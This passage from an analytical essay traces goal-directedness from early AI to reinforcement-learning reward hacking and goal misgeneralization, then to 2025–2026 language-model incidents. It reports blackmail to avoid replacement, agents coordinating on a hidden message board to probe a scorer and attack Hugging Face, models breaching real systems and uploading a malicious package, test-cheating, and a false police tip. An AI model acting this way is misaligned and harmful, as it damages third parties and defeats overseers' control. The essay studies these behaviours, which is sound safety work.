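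Two later approaches try to look beyond behaviour alone. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do, and then how much of that ability it uses for a given task. A program that could look up the drug's safety record but never did so would score low, while one without access to the record would not be penalised. Xu and Rivera instead look for signs of goals in a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for examining internal activity as well as behaviour. It warns that as systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims, because behaving well may also serve a system with other aims.

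### Where impressions and tests disagree

| System | Common impression | Does it change its choices when their effects change? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes in the 1944 film | A bully, a hero, a coward | No, the film is the same every time |
| ELIZA | A sympathetic listener | No |
| MYCIN | An adviser, at times a stubborn one | No, but its authors would change it |
| A trained classifier | A tool | No, unless people retrain it |
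| The pole-balancer, while learning | An engineering problem | Yes |
| A chatbot | Able to plan, with little desire | Sometimes, if somebody tells it |

The film and ELIZA are the clearest cases of people mistakenly seeing minds where none of the tests finds a goal. People made the opposite error with the 1983 pole-balancer. It met Kenton and colleagues' definition, but people who read about it treated it as a benchmark. It had no face and did not talk, and few people watched it.

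People's impressions and formal tests give the same result for the circle that stops jumping when the barrier has gone. The infants in that experiment and Kenton and colleagues use almost the same method. They look at whether behaviour adapts when the situation changes, as an agent's should. If people could watch a machine respond to such changes, their impressions would probably be fairly accurate. Usually they can't, so they judge the machine by how it talks.

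The tests support the claim that MYCIN had no goals of its own, at least if we consider what it would have done in a changed world. They give learning a more indirect role in the main explanation. Shakey passes with hardly any learning because it could make a new plan when somebody moved a block, while a trained classifier fails. Learning matters mainly because it can let the machine do the adapting that its team would otherwise do. None of the experiments tested whether people notice this change, and the example of ELIZA suggests that a few sentences of sympathetic conversation may impress them more.

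### From modern participants to the users of 1980

None of these studies included questions about expert systems. The people who rated ChatGPT in 2024 had seen years of news about AI, and many had used a chatbot, while a doctor at a terminal in 1978 had no comparable experience. Opinions may also change too fast for us to infer what people thought decades earlier. In Colombatto and colleagues' survey, 43% denied that ChatGPT had any consciousness, up from 33% in a similar survey 13 months earlier, though the added advice task may explain some of the difference.

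The studies also measured whether people think a machine can plan, feel or intend, but hardly examined whether people fear it. The students who called a triangle a bully, for example, attributed intentions to it without being afraid of it. The findings about infants are the most likely to hold for 1980, since there is little reason to think that babies have changed since then. But those findings concern things that move towards a goal or take turns in a conversation. MYCIN did not move, and its users were physicians who knew that they were talking to a computer.

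## Experiments with trained game-playing agents

In the 2010s, researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks and trained the resulting agents on video games and simulations. These agents could do nothing outside a game, but some of them pursued a score in ways their makers clearly had not intended. The main explanation predicts that people would find such programs unsettling, rather than amusing as the weakness explanation predicts.

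### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning repeats a short loop. At each step *t*:

1. The agent observes the state of its environment, sₜ, such as the picture on the screen.
2. Its policy, π, picks an action, aₜ. In these experiments the policy was usually a neural network that gave each possible action a probability.
3. The environment moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward, rₜ.

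Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over all the ways the game might go if the agent follows π, and γ is the discount factor, as before.

Suppose a cleaning robot has one mess left. If it cleans up and returns to its dock, it gets 3 points and its shift ends, which is what its owner wants. But it can also clean the mess for 1 point, tip out its bin, clean that up for another point, and carry on indefinitely. With γ at 0.9, the returns are:

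docking: 3

making messes: 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Training therefore favours the robot that makes messes. With γ at 0.5, the second figure drops to 1.33 and the robot docks. The reward is wrong in both cases, but the short-sighted learner doesn't expose the mistake. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unwanted solution that a poorer one would miss. A learner's weakness can thus hide a flaw in the design, which is one reason the two explanations are so hard to separate.

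### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

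The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. A program with gaps in its knowledge would not have timed its laps so well. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies besides designing rewards more carefully. The agent could imitate human players, people could rate its attempts, or it could infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. They noted that the last remedy might also fail, since an agent trained on games with small penalties for leaving the road might leave it too readily in a game where doing so mattered more. Human ratings could be exploited too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to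 grasp an object but learned to fool the person judging it by hovering between the object and the camera.

In the blog post, Clark and Amodei call the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but treat it as a sign of a general problem. People often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure, and this sometimes leads to dangerous actions. Clark and Amodei therefore had both of the predicted reactions, amusement at the boat and unease about what the same method might produce elsewhere. In 1983 Lenat had only been amused when H59 inflated its own score in EURISKO. The two programs misbehaved in much the same way, so the behaviour alone does not explain why the later researchers drew a more serious lesson.

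Surprise does not explain it either. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalling that one move shocked Go players so much that they thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Silver called it creative. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the misbehaviour of other agents on a single spectrum. In both, the algorithm found an unexpected way to score, and the difference was whether the score measured what people wanted, as it did for AlphaGo and, earlier, for TD-Gammon.

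### Surfing on a box

Some agents took advantage of the simulator instead of the reward. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward for touching the boxes. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

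The two teams drove each other through a series of strategies:

- After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
- After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
- About 10 million games later, the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.
- After 380 million games in all, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
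- The hiders then learned to lock up every box before they built anything.

Baker and colleagues expected the series to end with the locked ramps and were surprised when it continued. The seekers could ride a box because an agent in the simulator could push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, and any box it was gripping moved with it. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders and did, so the reward was not at fault, but their method would not work under real physics.

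In other cases a bug defeated the purpose of the game as well. *Back to Basics* (2018) reports on an agent that learned to play the arcade game *Q\*bert* by an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to a policy and favours those that score well. When the agent completed the first level in a certain way, the game failed to move on, the platforms blinked, and the score rose to nearly a million. The best previous score was around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The same collection describes an attempt to evolve a controller for braking aircraft as they land. The attempt produced near-perfect results suspiciously quickly, because the evolved controllers exploited a loophole in the calculation of the forces.

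### Concrete research problems

Six months before the blog post about the boat, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already turned behaviour of this kind into a research programme. They defined an accident as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designers had some other task in mind. They then set out five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

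- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- *Reward hacking.* If the reward is for seeing no mess, the robot closes its eyes.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not stray phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot may experiment with its mop, but not by putting it in an electrical socket.
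- *Distributional shift.* Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Chris Olah announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), where he wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and called the five problems minor for now. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could study accidents without invoking superintelligent machines.

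Amodei and colleagues argued that mistakes in designing rewards have general causes. One is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. They proposed experiments for several of the problems. In one, an agent would have to move a block through a room of vases, arranged differently each time, to test whether it could learn not to break things that nobody had told it to protect. They also suggested planting loopholes as trip wires to find out whether an agent would use them.

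*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) then introduced small test environments for many of these problems. Before that, one widely used collection offered a few safety tasks, all based on the cart-and-pole problem from the 1980s. As the designers expected, standard agents failed the new tests in which the reward was incomplete or wrong, because they were not designed to handle that possibility.

In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential for harm, whereas systems that control things directly can do damage that people may be unable to correct. That would put MYCIN among the safer programs, because it was designed only to give recommendations. They also suggested that reward hacking had received little study because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to do it dangerously, which is the weakness explanation.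 They did not regard all five problems as products of learning, and cited Weld and Etzioni's work on hand-built planners, in which a softbot deleted files for much the same reason that the robot breaks the vase.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple game where a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places.

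The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In training, going right had earned the same points as reaching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

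To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall instead, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The same training had given the system's critic, which had the same role as the pole-balancer's, a different wrong target. The critic rated positions just before the wall most highly, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its ratings.

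Similar results followed in other games:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It had trained where keys were scarce, and where keys were plentiful it went out of its way to collect all of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it already had.

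A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it reached the moved coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which reached it 55.5% of the time. Even that small advantage might have come from avoiding monsters and lava. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agent pursued it far more reliably.

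Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking in how well the agent scores on its training reward. The boat scored very well, and its designers could have corrected the reward. The CoinRun agent scored badly even though its reward, 10 points for the coin, was already correct. Its training rewarded one thing and it pursued another, a gap that Barto and Sutton had discussed in animals 40 years earlier.

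This failure also differs from ordinary brittleness, and Langosco and colleagues measured the difference using Orseau's method of comparing agent and device descriptions. They constructed paths in a small grid for two policies. One went to where its goal used to be, and the other had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The method gave the first a probability of over 99.9% of being an agent, and the second about 7%. An expert system on an unfamiliar case fails more like the second. The example was artificial and was used to check a definition, but it makes a contrast that the main explanation relies on more precise.

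In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a case that nobody had set up for the purpose. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following skilfully and lost points at every wrong sphere, although it could observe its losses. It ended up far worse off than if it had done nothing. When they flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck and lost little.

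Shah and colleagues claim only that such an agent's behaviour fits one goal and not another, not that it has a desire or even an internal representation of a goal. By Kenton and colleagues' stricter test, an agent that keeps following when this no longer earns reward is not choosing that action for its reward. Some of Shah and colleagues' examples don't suggest a will opposed to our own. They gave a language model ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. The model then replied "What's 6?" when they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknown values.

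### Arguments from ideal agents

The main arguments for worrying about goal-directed machines were older than these results. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals unless their designers prevented it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture that Omohundro gave in 2008, illustrates this with a chess robot:

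1. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to win it games of chess.
2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including actions that affect itself.
3. If somebody turns it off, it will play no more chess.
4. It will therefore try to prevent people from turning it off, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

The same reasoning leads it to seek more computing power and to copy itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called these arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to express them mathematically.

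Omohundro's robot is an ideal reasoner, and the second step requires far more than the CoinRun agent could do. His argument also doesn't depend on learning from data. He said he didn't care whether the system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or "production systems", the kind of program XCON was. If he was right, a powerful enough expert system with goals and a model of the world would have been dangerous too. But his claim is about danger, while the main explanation is about what people find intuitive.

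In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, but that members of his audiences had stood up red in the face and shouted objections. Some told him he was treating machines as people, and others said the argument applied only to evolved systems. He wrote this in January 2016, before the boat and most of the other examples here.

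### Whether the goal stays in the game

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that Omohundro's robot is impossible. People define the set of moves that a chess program searches, and its goal has meaning only within that set. Seizing a power supply is not a move in chess, so more computing power will only make the program play better chess. A military drone that was taught chess could well kill an opponent, but only because people had given it the ability to kill. The post applies this argument equally to symbolic rules and neural networks. Omohundro reaches the opposite conclusion, but neither argument depends on whether the system learns.

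The objection is sound for a program that can only output legal chess moves, but weaker when designers do not know everything their system can do. Baker and colleagues did not realise that the hide-and-seek simulator they had built allowed box surfing. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a false assumption, which the agent exploits, and that people also make false assumptions about the real world. The designers of a traffic-control system might assume, for example, that the road network's software has no security holes. Amodei and colleagues add that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute every reward, even the score of a board game. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with that hardware.

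None of the game-playing agents did this. They acted in ways their designers had not intended, but only within the program they were running in, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that an agent confined to a simulator cannot alter its own task. The disagreement is therefore about how much an agent's actions can affect, and the game results alone could not settle it.

### Did the experiments persuade anyone?

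The order of events suggests that the experiments mostly illustrated a worry researchers already had. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems* before he and Clark published the boat result. An undated set of notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, records his general reasoning that researchers had made most progress on tasks with simple goals, and that it could be dangerous if machines became much better at predicting and acting than people were at specifying what they want. Langosco and colleagues cite Omohundro and Bostrom for the dangers. They took the ideas for their cheese maze and their keys and chests from earlier online discussions of how learned goals might go wrong, and built the experiments to show a failure that others had predicted.

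The boat and the surfing seekers are better independent evidence because the researchers who trained them were not looking for this behavior. *Concrete Problems* also mentions earlier agents that had won video games by exploiting glitches, so the worry was based partly on real cases from the start.

Citations show that the boat became a standard example. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper, begins by saying it is well known that optimising a substitute measure can have unintended results, and gives the boat as its first example. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses it to teach students. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of such behaviour, which makes it harder to blame each one on a careless designer. But people also cite examples because they are vivid, so the citations don't show that the boat changed anyone's mind.

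Direct evidence is scarce. In a small pilot study that Gates describes in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, machine-learning researchers rated several introductions to AI safety. They tended to prefer the more technical texts to the more philosophical ones, which fits the idea that concrete results helped. However, the ratings covered how much they liked and agreed with each text and how informative it was, not whether it had made them worry. In *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% of those interviewed said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The questions covered alignment and the incentives Omohundro described, so discussing the arguments could evidently affect researchers' beliefs too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that researchers lack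 data on which safety arguments experts find most plausible.

Dharna and colleagues write that such stories have circulated among researchers mainly as "informal cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes". They collected 26, most of them newly documented, including some about the large models trained on internet data that came after the game-playing agents. They conclude that these models have not solved the old problems and can make them worse.

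## Evidence from language models that act

A language model is a large neural network that produces text. It starts out further from a goal-directed agent than the boat-racing program did, because the first stage of its training only teaches it to continue a passage. Developers added the other features in later stages. By 2026, language models were sending emails, filling in web forms and, in a few cases, breaking into other people's computers.

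### From predicting words to taking actions

In the first stage, the network reads part of a passage and gives every possible next word (strictly, piece of a word) a probability. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next word. If the passage begins "the patient has a high" and the next word is "fever", a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Training lowers the average error over a very large collection of text.

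This stage added two of the four features. The network learned from data, and it could work across many domains because the text covers almost every subject people write about. The stage did not add choosing by consequences, because the passage already exists and the network's guess about one word cannot change the next. Such a model looked like a better version of phone autocomplete.

The second stage uses human feedback. People compare two replies to the same request, and a second network learns to score replies so that

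P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If reply A scores two points higher than reply B, people are expected to prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then shifted the language model towards replies with high scores. This added a limited form of choosing by consequences, because training now selected words for their effect on a judge. A reply that only looks right can score as high as a correct one. Still, the resulting chatbot answered one message at a time.

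In the third stage, developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), tries a solution and receives a reward if the tests pass. Choosing by consequences now extends over long sequences of steps, and the risk of reward hacking extends with it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this specification gaming, and the boat that circled its three targets was an example.

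The last remaining feature, acting over many steps in an environment, came with the addition of tools. A separate program runs any command it finds in the model's output and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

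Language models therefore had learning and broad ability before they looked much like agents. The same trained model can answer a tax question or work through someone's inbox, but only the inbox work looks like an agent's. This fits the formal tests of goals, in which learning plays an indirect role.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, researchers tested what happens when a model's instructions conflict with its employer's plans. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* covers 16 models from several companies. Each played "Alex", an AI that handled email for a fictional firm and could send messages without approval. The main version worked like this:

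1. The instructions told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests.
2. Emails revealed that the firm was changing direction, and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared the new aims.
3. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.
4. The rest suggested that nobody else could stop the replacement in time.

The instructions did not suggest blackmail. In a second scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and somebody claiming to represent a rival firm asked for confidential blueprints. The table shows how often some of the models took the harmful action, as a percentage of 100 runs.

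| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked a document, in a single run. The harmful actions therefore depended on the situation and were not random errors. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high for a forbidden action.

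In an earlier demonstration, a Claude model listed five options, with arguments for and against each, before it wrote to Kyle. The options included doing nothing and suggesting a discussion. At least in its written reasoning, the model chose by predicted consequences, and MYCIN never did anything like this.

### Cheating on coding tasks

The explainer *Natural Emergent Misalignment* describes a study, published in November 2025, in which researchers took a model that had finished its first stage of training and trained it on more text, 1% of which described ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick was to end a program before the tests ran, so that the testing software recorded a pass. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude.

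According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The researchers had told the model about the cheats, so the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided. The more important result is that the bad behaviour spread beyond cheating in programming exercises to other kinds of misconduct, whereas the CoinRun agent's mistaken goal affected only how it played the game.

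### Agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

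Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

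The agents could already produce the flags, but they thought the automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked. This seems to have been the main motive for the attack. METR understands that OpenAI never had such a check and that the flags would have been enough.

EURISKO's rule H59 had also raised its score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the intended work. But H59 used a single method, while the agents divided up the work, assigned tasks and pursued several plans at once. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to maximise its own score.

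Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they worked hard to tamper with records. Their deception was mostly aimed at the scorer. This evidence is limited because the investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In September, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of a later incident, in which a swarm of its agents turned a little-known German wiki into a message board.

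### Claude on the open internet

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The researchers identified two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

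Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

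### A false tip, and MYCIN

One of the smaller incidents contrasts most clearly with an expert system. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in and submitted the tip form. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) quotes the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty.

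MYCIN's instructions were its rules and a doctor's answers. If it had printed a false statement about a murder, its builders could have searched the program for the rule or template responsible and found out who had put it there. Claude's instructions did not mention police, murders or witnesses, and no programmer wrote the witness's sentence it sent or decided that it should send it. Its developers had let the model choose its task, the webpage provided an empty form, and training on a vast amount of human writing had presumably made such a sentence a likely way to fill in the form.

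The remedies differed in the same way. When MYCIN gave bad advice, somebody could add a rule, but Anthropic had no rule to correct in this case. IANS reports that the company instead restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

The tip is poor evidence that Claude had an aim. The model had nothing obvious to gain by misleading the police, and filling in a form as a person might is enough to explain the tip. Like MYCIN's cholera advice, it looked right to anybody who saw only the text. The larger difference is that Claude's tip went to the police without anyone checking it, while a doctor would have reviewed MYCIN's advice before treating a patient.

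Haiku 4.5 was not one of Anthropic's most capable models, and the damage was slight, but IANS links the October incidents to a White House directive that AI companies secure their systems. If people worried only about powerful programs, as the weakness explanation holds, a false tip should have caused little more than embarrassment. However, the directive followed a summer of more serious break-ins, so this case alone can hardly explain it.

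### Playing a part

A language model learns to continue text, so perhaps Claude blackmailed Kyle because that kind of story continues with blackmail. The emails described an AI with a mission, a man with a guilty secret and a deadline. Anthropic later accepted much of this account. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival. Anthropic's researchers have also discussed Claude as something like a character in a story that an AI is writing.

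The experiments on assigned goals also support the sceptics. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the blueprint scenario, arranged in four opposing pairs, and it leaked documents at least occasionally with each one. The rate ranged from 84% when the goal was individual autonomy to 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. A model that works for either side of a dispute, depending on its instructions, seems to be playing a role rather than acting on a commitment of its own.

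The main reply is that a model can do harm even if it is only playing a role. If the emails had been real, Kyle would have received the same threat either way. Another reply draws on an experiment in which the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and that it was a test 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the first group and 6.5% of the second. A model that was only playing a role should have been at least as ready to misbehave when it believed it was in a test. This is suggestive but not decisive because, as the researchers point out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

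If the sceptics are right about the source of this behaviour, learning matters more to the main explanation, because MYCIN had been given no stories about rebellious machines and so could not have imitated one.

### Contrived tests

The blackmail scenario was artificial. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they removed the harmless alternatives. They called another scenario, in which the model could let Kyle die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". Most of the models tested in that scenario cancelled the alert at least sometimes. The researchers reported that they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

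Models can also detect when they are being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose output mentioned being tested so often that the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. This weakens evidence of good behaviour as well as bad. Anthropic says newer models no longer show the blackmail behaviour, but a model that recognises a famous test might behave well only in that test.

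In the researchers' defence, they had adjusted the prompts only for Claude, yet models from other companies blackmailed at similar rates. Nobody designed the 2026 incidents to produce misconduct, but sceptics can answer that those incidents were hardly ordinary use. The most serious ones took place in exercises where the models were told to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the faulty set-up and concludes that no model decided to break out. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

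That defence works less well for the police tip, which had nothing to do with hacking. The set-up can explain why harm was possible, but not why models in the same situation behaved differently. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

### Reading too much into transcripts

Much of the evidence about motives comes from chains of thought, which are easily read as confessions. According to one headline about the coding study, for example, the AI had hidden "dangerous intent" 70% of the time. METR's June ratings of incidents depend partly on how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its task, so someone has to judge what the agent knew.

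Anthropic made a mistake of this kind, but in the model's favour. In July 2026 it reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 had written many times that it was in a simulation. By September the researchers had concluded that they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its statements.

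They changed their view after running experiments. In a method called resampling, they restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, altered the evidence in front of it, and watched what it did next:

- When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, it admitted more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed.
- When they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it stopped.
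- When they gave Opus 4.7 hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

This method is close to the formal tests of goal-directedness, which also change the circumstances and check whether behaviour changes in response. It provides better evidence against the objection than a closer reading of transcripts could, because its conclusions are based on actions. The researchers also looked inside the network for a difference between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, but found only weak signs of one.

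### Motives and blame

Harvey, who held that the robots "could not care less", also concluded that people could blame the risks exclusively on human users. The incidents partly fit this conclusion, since people wrote the impossible exercises, left the internet connection open and turned off the safeguards. But no user asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from communicating at all. Blame would have to fall on developers who did not foresee what their system would do, a failure Wiener had warned about in 1960.

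Harvey may well be right that the agents did not care about anything, but an agent can be goal-directed, in the sense that matters for risk, without caring. It only has to select its actions for their effects. The agents on the message board behaved as if they were doing this, giving up approaches that seemed unlikely to get past the scorer and looking for others.

### Behaviour and lasting goals

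The incidents are good evidence that these systems can keep working towards a result for hours or days, cross boundaries they have recognised, and find steps that nobody wrote. They are much weaker evidence that a model has goals of its own that last from one task to the next. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise the model was given. Even on the message board, much of what lasted was in the messages. The agent that started the board passed its research to another agent with the same exercise, and that second agent then organised a large part of the cheating.

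A lasting goal should show up under many different instructions. The closest evidence of this is the blackmail by models that had no assigned goal and faced replacement by a system with the same priorities. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed in that version, so its earlier threats probably served the goal in its instructions. Claude Opus 4 still did so 86% of the time. Models that blackmailed in this version sometimes argued that their work had been good for the company, and sometimes doubted that the replacement was really the same. The researchers could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, how much from bad reasoning and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

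Other work suggests that many failures serve no goal at all. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026) describes a paper called *The Hot Mess of AI*, which divides a model's errors into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first always errs in the same direction. The paper found that as tasks got harder and chains of reasoning longer, variance came to account for most of the error. Critics in the alignment field disputed the conclusion that coherent scheming is therefore the lesser danger. The July attack gives them some support, since hundreds of agents pursued one goal throughout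 a long and difficult task, although a single episode cannot show how common that is.

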